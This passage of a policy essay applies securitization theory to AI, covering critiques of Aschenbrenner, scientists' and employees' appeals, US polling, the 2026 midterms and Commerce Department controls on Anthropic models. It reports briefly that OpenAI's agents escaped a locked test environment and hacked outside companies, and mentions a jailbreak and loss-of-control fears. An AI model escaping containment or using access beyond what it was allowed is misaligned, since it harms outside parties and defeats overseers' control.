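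Some of the classifications are also open to dispute. In *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute to his colleague, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, given that the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also suggests that Sears could have included the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which he considers an excellent example of great-power cooperation. That example would support Sears's emphasis on consensus between great powers, but it fits less well with his emphasis on humanity, because the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 partly to ensure that each could still retaliate.

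Factors other than national rivalry could explain the failures. Protecting the ozone layer was comparatively cheap because industry could replace the harmful chemicals without rebuilding the world's energy supply. Limiting global warming is expensive, and cost alone might explain much of the difference in outcomes. It is also hard to see how rivalry over national power caused the failure to protect biodiversity.

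Other explanations depend less on which claim about security won. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) finds that policymakers in a world divided into states tend to "eternalize" threats such as nuclear weapons and climate change, which suggests that policymakers come to treat these threats as permanent. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) traces the nuclear powers' refusal to disarm partly to "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of itself. A government that has relied on deterrence for seventy years may be afraid to give it up, even if no rival is catching up militarily.

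The cases suggest that claims of a threat to all humanity are less likely to succeed when great powers are rivals, and the atomic talks of 1946 show how that can happen. But the cases do not show that national security arguments always defeat such claims. Sears also classified AI as a failure while the outcome was still undecided, so events since early 2023 are a better test of his theory than that classification.

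### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

Gideon Futerman applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* soon after it appeared in 2024. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". These counts are weak evidence by themselves, since an author can mention national security in order to reject it. His count of the word "existential" is stronger evidence. Of Aschenbrenner's seven uses, three described an "existential race" with China, and only one clearly meant the danger AI poses to humanity.

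Futerman argues that the essay helps to create the race because leaders who believe that national survival depends on being first will race even if nobody is racing against them. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb programme had failed, and later feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. A government that believes this would be unlikely to accept a moratorium or a single international project, because both would mean giving up the lead.

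He thinks this also undermines Aschenbrenner's plan to win a long lead and then use some of it to work on safety. To pay for the project, the government would first have to persuade itself that supremacy is a matter of survival. Then, at the most tense moment, it would have to persuade itself that supremacy can wait. A security establishment that had spent years preparing to win would make that decision, and the scientists most worried about safety might no longer be involved. Something like this happened after 1945, when the advocates of international control lost influence over nuclear policy.

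Futerman also sees a danger of war. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. If China believed this and saw an American project nearing completion, it might attack before its nuclear deterrent became useless. Futerman also finds hope in this danger, because states that expect a race to end in war have a reason to avoid one. He adds that an agreement should be easier to reach before superintelligence exists than agreement on the Baruch Plan was, because neither side yet has a weapon to give up.

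The argument is strongest as a criticism of Aschenbrenner's reasoning. Futerman points out that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause as "clearly not the way", uses this to support his national security programme, and then uses national security to explain why a pause is impossible. Abiri takes a similar view of the wider American debate, arguing that policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation".

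Futerman's argument is weaker as a claim about what Aschenbrenner's essay caused. American commissions had warned of Chinese leadership in AI since at least 2021, so the race might have looked much the same without the essay. Futerman grants that it was unclear how seriously people outside AI safety circles took Aschenbrenner. Since Futerman wrote, private companies have kept up rapid progress without a government project, which weakens one of his supporting arguments. He suggested that AGI might be so expensive that only such a project could build it, in which case avoiding national securitization would slow the technology down.

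### Can national measures protect everyone?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept much of Sears's theory but think the two kinds of securitization can sometimes help each other. For example, a government that fears a biological attack on its own people might require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of orders for dangerous DNA sequences. It would be acting for its own citizens, but preventing someone from building a pathogen would also protect people in other countries.

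The other main example concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who copies them can run the system. The United States might order its companies to protect their weights better purely to stop China from stealing them. The same security measures would also keep out criminals and terrorists, and might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. This would benefit humanity even if the US government did not intend it to.

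They also argue that national measures can prepare the way for international ones, because getting one state to act is easier than starting with a negotiation between many. States dismantled their biological weapons programmes after weighing their national interests, and only then negotiated the convention. If this is right, national security thinking contributed a good deal to one of Sears's four partial successes.

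The biological weapons precedent is only partly encouraging. The United States sacrificed little by renouncing its biological weapons because it had a large nuclear arsenal. The same approach may not work for advanced AI, which both sides badly want and many officials expect to be the most valuable military technology there is. A state can also sign a convention and secretly violate it, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

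Securing model weights is also a mixed example. Better security reduces theft, but it also protects the leader's advantage, which is why Aschenbrenner wants it. It does not stop developers from publishing their weights for anyone to download.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that securitizing AI as a threat to one nation can conflict with securitizing it as a threat to all humanity. They expect states that securitize AI nationally to militarize it, spend more on the race and take less care. In an extreme case, they write, a state might bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining an insurmountable lead. They think the danger a government has in mind matters most. Cyberattacks, engineered diseases and systems that escape control also threaten a government's rivals, so its precautions against them will often help those rivals, whereas a government that mainly fears losing to a rival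 will aim its precautions at that rival.

Like his critics, Futerman supports better cybersecurity and restrictions on the spread of model weights, but he thinks a government can adopt them through ordinary politics, without telling the country that its survival depends on winning. This seems right for the modest measures, since ordinary laws already make other industries protect dangerous materials. It is less clear for the most demanding ones. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a system in which the state registers, monitors and controls every powerful model would probably require somebody to securitize AI first.

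### Three appeals on behalf of humanity

Since Sears finished his work, scientists, AI company employees and a Chinese Communist Party journal have all warned that people could lose control of AI. They differ in how much they ask for.

| Appeal | Who makes it | What is in danger | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023–24 | Scientists from China and the West | Humanity | International governance and joint technical research |
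| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | People's ability to understand and control AI | American support for an international effort to build tools for slowing down |
| Essay in *Qiushi*, November 2026 | The Party's theory journal | Human survival, among much else | Gradual, inclusive global governance |

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of leading Chinese and Western researchers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed the statements from the meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. The participants often wrote of "humanity" and of "states" in the plural, and one of the 2024 statements warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". But they thought that research and "a prudent international governance regime" could deal with most of the danger. They described a threat to everyone but did not ask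 for emergency powers, so their statements are calmer than the one-sentence warning about extinction that many AI scientists and executives signed in 2023.

The Dialogues show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on a description of the danger. Such agreement has some value, because in several of Sears's cases experts described a threat to humanity long before governments did. But many experts also agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons, and governments still pursued their own policies.

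The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from people with far more influence over the technology, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They write of "a real risk" that AI will advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", now that companies may be close to automating AI research. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

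Events in the weeks before the letter had made its warning easier to believe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism on 4 June. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The public could now read about a small example of loss of control, which had still been a forecast when Aschenbrenner wrote.

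The letter is nonetheless cautious by the standards of securitization theory. The joint statement doesn't contain the words "extinction" or "humanity", and its signatories request tools that would make a slowdown possible, not the slowdown itself. This restraint probably helped attract so many signatures. Some of the personal comments beneath the letter go much further. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." An Anthropic employee calls American support "existential" for "the liberties of the free world" and for the prosperity of all. The same sentence about pacing could therefore appeal both to people who want to protect humanity and to people who want to protect a group of countries.

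The essay in *Qiushi* carries a different kind of authority because the journal belongs to a ruling party. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. During an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan argues that no country could handle such dangers alone. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

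These are strong words for an official Chinese publication, but they take up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan gives more space to deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, autonomous weapons and many countries' lack of chips and data. Qing Yuan proposes moving forward step by step, with the United Nations at the centre, and does not set a deadline or call for a halt. A classic securitizing move would probably do both.

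Qing Yuan also accuses "certain countries" of *fan anquanhua*, or treating too many things as security matters. This clearly means the United States and its partners, since the examples are repeated rounds of export controls and exclusive clubs of states that bypass the UN. Qing Yuan argues that this behaviour has destroyed trust between the great powers and blocked cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The argument is very close to Sears's theory, but it blames only one side. Qing Yuan does not ask whether China's own drive to lead in AI has had the same effect.

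Aschenbrenner similarly uses the shared danger to argue for a long American lead. Each author accepts that AI could escape human control and argues that the other country should therefore make concessions.

### What would agreement between the great powers require?

In Sears's theory, the great powers would have to agree that AI threatens all of humanity, that this threat matters more than their other concerns, and that it calls for extraordinary action. The United States and China could agree on the first point but not on the other two. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* finds this kind of gap among the United States, the European Union and China, whose official texts describe AI threats in increasingly similar ways but whose practical measures still differ.

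Even if two governments both wanted to slow down, each would need some assurance that the other would do so too. Axios compares AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer everyone to slow down. States are in a similar position, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the mere possibility of superintelligence could set off "an intense security dilemma and arms race". One of the three risks it names is that humanity could lose control of AI altogether.

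Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, proposes a more modest start in an interview with a Chinese news site, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026). He suggests that the United States and China first agree on red lines around loss of control and malicious use. They could begin by monitoring safety incidents and reporting them to each other, and then bring in more countries. He says states currently lack even a shared framework for recognizing an incident or deciding who is responsible for it. But he sees a basis for common rules in the two countries' dependence on each other's technology, since American chips matter in China and Chinese models are popular around the world.

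Sears's three conditions give a mixed picture for 2026. The distribution of power is unfavourable because the two leading countries are close in AI and each fears the other will pull ahead. The domestic groups have shifted more. In 2025, OpenAI cited China as a reason to relieve it of regulation. By July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the call for tools to slow down, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The companies could still return to the argument about China if a slowdown threatened to cost them money.

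The beliefs of political leaders are the hardest to judge. An essay in *Qiushi* shows what the Party is willing to print, and Miailhe notes that China's official AI safety framework of September 2026 also names loss of control as a risk. But a government can list a risk without saying what it would give up to avoid it. The scientists, the employees and the journal cannot commit a great power to anything. They have brought the claim that AI threatens all humanity closer to the centre of politics than it was when Sears wrote, but they have not yet produced the kind of agreement that his theory requires.

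### Who speaks for humanity?

Some scholars doubt that such an agreement would be as beneficial as it seems. Sears proposes that security policy should protect humankind instead of the nation. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond that this proposal is itself a securitizing move, and that "humanity" is a less harmless referent object than it seems.

Their first worry is that the word "humanity" hides inequality. People differ in how much they contribute to extreme risks and how exposed they are to them, but a policy that protects "humanity" treats them as a single vulnerable population. The category has also excluded people. Colonial powers classed some peoples as "savages" who belonged to nature more than to mankind, and states have justified wars and interventions as a defence of civilization.

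Hobson and Corry also worry about who would act. Security thinking developed around sovereign states that claim the right to decide when an emergency exists. If it is applied to the whole planet, someone still has to make that decision, probably those who are already powerful. Hobson and Corry fear that existential security would become "the practices of a global security elite". Their extreme example is Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which leads him to consider worldwide surveillance to prevent anyone from using a catastrophic technology.

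A freeze on AI agreed between Washington, Beijing and a handful of companies might make everyone safer, but it might also fix the present ranking of countries in place, with most of humanity absent from the talks. According to World Bank figures cited by Qing Yuan, a few developed countries hold 87 per cent of large models, 86 per cent of AI start-ups and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. Miailhe reports that some African countries already feel pressure to join the AI race while still building their electricity and internet networks, and that many countries fear a new technological dependence. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that governments should take Anthropic's warnings seriously but not use them as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

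The objection applies more to the measures taken in response to the danger than to the danger itself. If an AI system killed everyone, the inequalities among its victims would not make the word "humanity" misleading. But most of the politics would happen earlier, in decisions about who may build powerful systems, who inspects them and who goes without them. Hobson and Corry do not offer another way to organize those decisions, and a return to purely national security would leave poorer countries with even less say.

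Sears had come to share some of these doubts. Belfield quotes him as asking "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitting that his own work had glossed over differences between communities. Sears thought that different communities might fear different threats and want different responses. Calling existential risk a "global priority" therefore, in his view, "demands a truly global discussion". Such a discussion is harder to achieve than great-power consensus, and the two aims could conflict, since two governments can reach an agreement much faster than two hundred.

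## Who has to accept that AI is a security threat, and have they?

The commissions, companies and scientists who call AI a danger have so far made only securitizing moves. In the 1998 version of the theory, such a move succeeds only if an audience accepts it, and scholars still disagree about the audience more than about any other part of the theory.

### An audience that nobody defined

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describe the audience as the people a speaker tries to convince that exceptional procedures are justified. This makes the audience whoever the speaker addresses, even if those people cannot authorize anything. *'Securitization' revisited* reports that Wæver later accepted that the term needs "a better definition and probably differentiation". The school's account of emergencies adds to the confusion. As Floyd describes it, the executive decides both that an emergency exists and what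 to do about it, and an executive with that much authority hardly needs an audience. Floyd adds that few securitizations today fit this account.

In 2005 the political scientist Thierry Balzacq put the audience at the centre of the theory. He called securitization a "situated interactive activity" (quoted in Baele and Thomson), in which the listeners, the circumstances and the speaker's power all affect the result. Listeners judge a warning by what they already know and fear, so the same one may persuade them at one time but not at another. Baele and Thomson also cite research in which people's ideology affected whether they accepted that migrants were a threat. The weakness of Balzacq's approach is that an analyst can explain almost any outcome afterwards by pointing to the context.

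Building on Balzacq, Roe (2008) divided the audience in two in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, a study of Tony Blair's decision to take Britain into the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The general public can give *moral support* by agreeing that something is a security issue, while Parliament can give *formal support* by agreeing to the extraordinary means of dealing with it. Roe considers formal support more important. Blair failed to win over public opinion, but still took Britain to war after the House of Commons voted for it by 412 to 149.

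Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka use the term "enabling audience" for the group whose agreement empowers somebody to act. For AI, this group depends on the measure proposed. Only Congress can fund a new Manhattan Project, for example, whereas the president can restrict chip exports under laws that Congress passed years ago.

### Five American audiences

In the United States, a claim that AI is a security threat may need the agreement of any of these groups:

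| Audience | What it can give | What acceptance would look like |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Moral support, votes, tolerance of the costs | Most people say that AI threatens something vital and that they would accept a particular exceptional measure |
| Congress | Laws, money, new powers | A statute that grants unusual powers and gives the threat as the reason |
| The executive | Orders, staff, use of existing powers | Officials change what they do and cite the danger |
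| The courts | Permission for a measure to stand | Judges defer to the government's account of the threat when somebody challenges the measure |
| AI companies | Information, access to their systems, cooperation | Companies do more than the law clearly requires and do not sue |

The same body can be speaker and audience at different times. The White House is a speaker when it asks Congress for powers, but it was the audience for OpenAI's March 2025 proposals. Schmidt's commission wrote mainly to convince government leaders, so its report could have succeeded even if most voters had never heard of it.

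Behaviour is also an uncertain guide to belief. A company may comply because it fears losing government contracts, and a judge may uphold an order because a statute allows it, even if neither thinks AI is dangerous. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka discuss a proposal to treat a change of policy as the sign that an audience has accepted that a threat exists. This makes the theory less useful, because a researcher who infers acceptance from the policy cannot then use acceptance to explain the policy.

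### A worried public

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026, all based on random samples, and found more negative than positive views of AI among Americans in every one. The Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent more excited, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one when Pew first asked in 2021.

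The other four surveys used different questions. In Quinnipiac University's telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good and 34 per cent expected more good than harm. In an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults in October, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent called it "extremely good". Gallup's survey of 3,270 adults in May and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,320 adults in June and July also found more negative than positive views of AI.

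People can dislike AI without thinking of it as a security threat, for example because they expect it to take their jobs. Two polls from September 2026 covered matters closer to security. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, in which 64 per cent said that AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

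The other poll was Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. It asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned.

It is easy to read too much into the total of 73 per cent, because somebody who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could still be "somewhat concerned" about what AI "could potentially" do. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June, that used a more demanding question. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but left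 AI off that list.

The two polls are not strictly comparable, since one asked adults and the other registered voters, and the voters answered before OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape in July. But the wording probably explains much of the gap. In Roe's terms, the public gives broad but weak moral support. Perhaps these voters see nothing a politician could do about extinction, or perhaps saying "likely" to a pollster commits them to nothing. Either way, politicians had little to fear from ignoring them in June.

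People may also have a different danger in mind. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. This fear of criminals, enemies and perhaps governments could justify giving the police more AI as easily as it could justify limiting the technology.

Party loyalty affects how concerned people are about AI, as the research on migration would suggest. In the AP-NORC survey, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

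Americans are also more worried about AI than most people elsewhere. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Anyone who claims that AI threatens all humanity is therefore addressing an audience that mostly likes AI.

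### Concern is not consent

Pollsters ask far less often whether people would accept exceptional measures, and most measures they ask about are ordinary. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Governments already set standards for aircraft and medicines without declaring an emergency, so these answers show support for politicizing AI more than for securitizing it.

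A compulsory halt to development would be closer to an extraordinary measure. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. The institute campaigns for such limits, and "until safety is proven" is an attractive condition. Other polls suggest that people want less. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), most of the 1,007 likely voters it surveyed in June 2026 preferred rules for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no rules. That institute also campaigns on AI safety, and it drew its respondents from panels that anyone could join.

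Support for a pause also varies somewhat with the wording of the question. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, asked about a pause on some AI research in more neutral terms than earlier polls had used, and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. The earlier polls had found around 60 per cent in favour.

Even these questions do not test support for exceptional measures, because people can favour a pause and still expect Congress to debate it and courts to review it. When a Fox News poll asked voters who should oversee AI, only 11 per cent chose the president, compared with 28 per cent for the tech industry itself, 26 per cent for state governments and 24 per cent for Congress. In the AP-NORC survey, 39 per cent said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. People with these views might tolerate emergency powers in a crisis, but they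 have not endorsed giving those powers to anyone.

The polls also suggest that people accept AI as a threat more readily than China, which is surprising because Wæver's theory suggests that a rival state should be easier to securitize than a technology. In the Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development meant to keep the United States ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC survey, eight in ten thought that human control should be a high priority for the government, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China.

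Some of those voters may fear China and still think that haste is a bad way to compete, but the claim about a rival seems to have persuaded officials more than the public. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Officials, who have formal power, and the public, which can give only moral support, are worried about different things.

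### Does it matter how somebody describes the danger?

Experiments can show whether warnings cause concern, because they give different messages to randomly chosen groups. Polls cannot, because people who are already worried may pay more attention to warnings. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed the harm it already does, or stressed its benefits.

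Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe. They did not make people less worried about present harms such as bias, as some critics had feared they would. Participants remained much more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read. The result is evidence that a securitizing move can shift opinion in the intended direction. It is weaker evidence about securitization as a whole, because a person can become more worried without wanting to give the government new powers.

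Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how people respond to talk of an AI arms race in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told all participants that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three articles, which urged the United States to stay ahead, warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or appealed to common humanity. Participants tended to agree weakly that the United States should invest more in military AI, and also that it should work hard to cooperate with China. The articles did little to change these views.

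The experiment dates from 2018, when few people had knowingly used a powerful AI system, but it still suggests caution about polls that make people choose between racing and being careful. Many people seem to see no contradiction between competing with China and cooperating with it, so a forced choice can make opinion look more settled than it is.

### Everyday AI and abstract AI

People may resist frightening claims about AI products they know but accept such claims about systems they have never seen. Max (2025) makes an argument of this kind in *High vs. Low AGI*, which distinguishes commercial AI sold to the public from systems that states build for defence and intelligence. The paper draws on a psychological finding that people think about familiar things in concrete detail and about distant things in abstract terms.

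A researcher who works with a commercial model every day knows its strengths and weaknesses, and can draw on that experience to question an official who calls the model a threat to civilization. Almost nobody has direct experience of a rival's secret military AI, so a frightening account of it meets little resistance. Max adds that governments can themselves keep people from gaining direct experience of AI by classifying the work.

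The evidence does not support extending the argument to the general public. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since the summer of 2024, and that about one in four adults used chatbots daily. Yet more adults expected AI to have a bad effect on them and on society than a good one, and most thought it was advancing too quickly. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University also reported that use was rising while views were getting worse. Gallup found the same pattern between countries and called it the "Paradox of the Worried West". According to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future.

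These comparisons are only a rough test. The people who use AI most may not be the ones who worry most, and wealthy countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways. A better study would follow the same people as they started to use AI. Max's own examples are researchers and European companies, who have much more at stake in AI than a casual chatbot user. His argument is also about resistance to treating AI as a security threat, and a regular user can resent AI's effect on jobs and still oppose a ban. The preference for slowing AI over stopping it fits that reading.

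The part of the argument about distant systems has a different problem. If abstract threats met little resistance, it should be easy to persuade people that AI poses a danger of extinction. Some voters accept this, but few treat it as a political priority, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants cared more about immediate harms. Distance may make a claim harder to contradict but also easier to ignore. The boundary between the two kinds of AI is also less clear than it was, since the agents that escaped from testing in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, whose chatbot millions of people use at work.

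### The midterm elections of November 2026

Elections connect moral support to formal support because voters choose the people who can authorize a measure. Before the midterms, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 per cent preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. Democrats then won both houses of Congress by wide margins and will take control in January 2027.

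According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The results should therefore not be read as a vote on the dangers of AI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry had done poorly while groups favouring AI safety had done well, and concluded that strong legislation had become much more likely.

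The election therefore changed who sits in the enabling audience, but the new members have not yet voted on anything. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. Congress could also pass laws on chatbots for children and on who pays for data centres without any claim about survival, as it does with other consumer and energy laws, and this would make AI more politicized without making it any more securitized.

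## Have governments taken extraordinary measures over AI?

In the first half of 2026, the Trump administration labelled an American AI company a national security risk, then ordered it to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models. It took both steps without waiting for Congress to decide whether AI is a threat. Officials cited a statute for each step, but nobody had used those statutes in this way before. Whether the measures were extraordinary depends on how securitization theory should treat a new use of an existing power.

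### A test for "extraordinary"

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's 1998 book gives secrecy, conscription and limits on basic rights as examples of what a security claim can justify. Together with the book's emphasis on breaking rules, these suggest four questions to ask about a measure that a government justifies by a threat:

1. Does the government break or suspend a rule, or stretch it well beyond its earlier meaning?
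2. Does it skip a step that such decisions normally go through, such as consultation, notice or a vote?
3. Does it hide the measure, or the reasons for it, from people who would normally see them?
4. Does it let the threat override other goods, such as trade or free speech, that it would normally weigh?

The first two questions matter most, because governments keep many ordinary things secret, including tax records and bids for contracts, and every budget puts some goods ahead of others.

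The main difficulty is that the law already provides for emergencies. Floyd takes her fairly low bar for exceptional measures from legal scholars who studied the war on terror. One of them, Austin Sarat, argues that when Parliament passes laws that set out what the government may do in an emergency, the rule of law is "preserved, rather than suspended". A measure can therefore be both lawful and exceptional.

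For example, the US Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the usual duty to consult the public before making a rule. Officials who skip the consultation in those cases therefore break no law.

Comparing a measure with what the same office usually does under the same law is therefore more useful than asking only whether the measure is legal. This comparison also has a weakness, because an exception becomes normal if the office repeats it often enough.

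### Chip controls: from exception to routine

That is roughly what happened with computer chips. In August 2022 the US Commerce Department told Nvidia and AMD by letter that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China. In October it published wider rules on advanced chips and the equipment for making them, under the 2018 act. Officials said China would use the chips for advanced weapons, military planning and human rights abuses.

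These controls were fairly exceptional when they began. The letters were private, the rules took effect before the public could comment, and the department put security ahead of the companies' sales in a very large market. By 2026 the controls had become familiar. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce fairly regularly sends exporters of chips and chip-making equipment "is-informed" letters, which privately tell a company that it needs a licence and are often followed by public restrictions.

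The controls have also become negotiable. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that extended them to model weights, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". In August the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some weaker AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. It would probably not have sold these exemptions if it thought the nation's survival depended on the controls.

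### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order cites "new national security considerations" and relies on the president's general authority instead of a particular statute.

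The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of AI models, and a "voluntary framework" for the most capable ones. Developers who take part can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

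Formally, this is ordinary policy, because it compels no company to do anything. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, concluded in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the administration still had "little appetite to regulate" the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that the order mostly continued to rely on voluntary testing and existing powers, and warned that it could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Section 3(c) conceded little, however, because, as Just Security pointed out, the president could not lawfully have set up a licensing system without authority from Congress.

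The order meets only the criterion of secrecy. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) notes in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. Without the text, the public cannot check how voluntary the framework is.

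### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department took a much more forceful step. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about two models it had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving access to any foreigner anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

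The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

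Mayer Brown considers the use of both grounds new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to the model's weights or source code. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter also covered people elsewhere with no intelligence role, such as an office worker in Canada.

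The letter did not go through normal review either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed it. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that is-informed letters do not require the sign-off that licence applications need. His description is fair, but officials developed the procedure for letters about particular customers. Commerce could instead have published a control for every model above a stated technical threshold, so that other developers would have known whether it covered their models.

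The government did not publish the letter, and Anthropic complained that it contained no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It described the method as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do, and argued that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

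Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the danger. Kessler said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre carries out such evaluations. He declined to confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about the models' guardrails with the White House before the letter went out. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis. Outsiders cannot judge whether the threat justified the response, because the government has not shown them the evidence.

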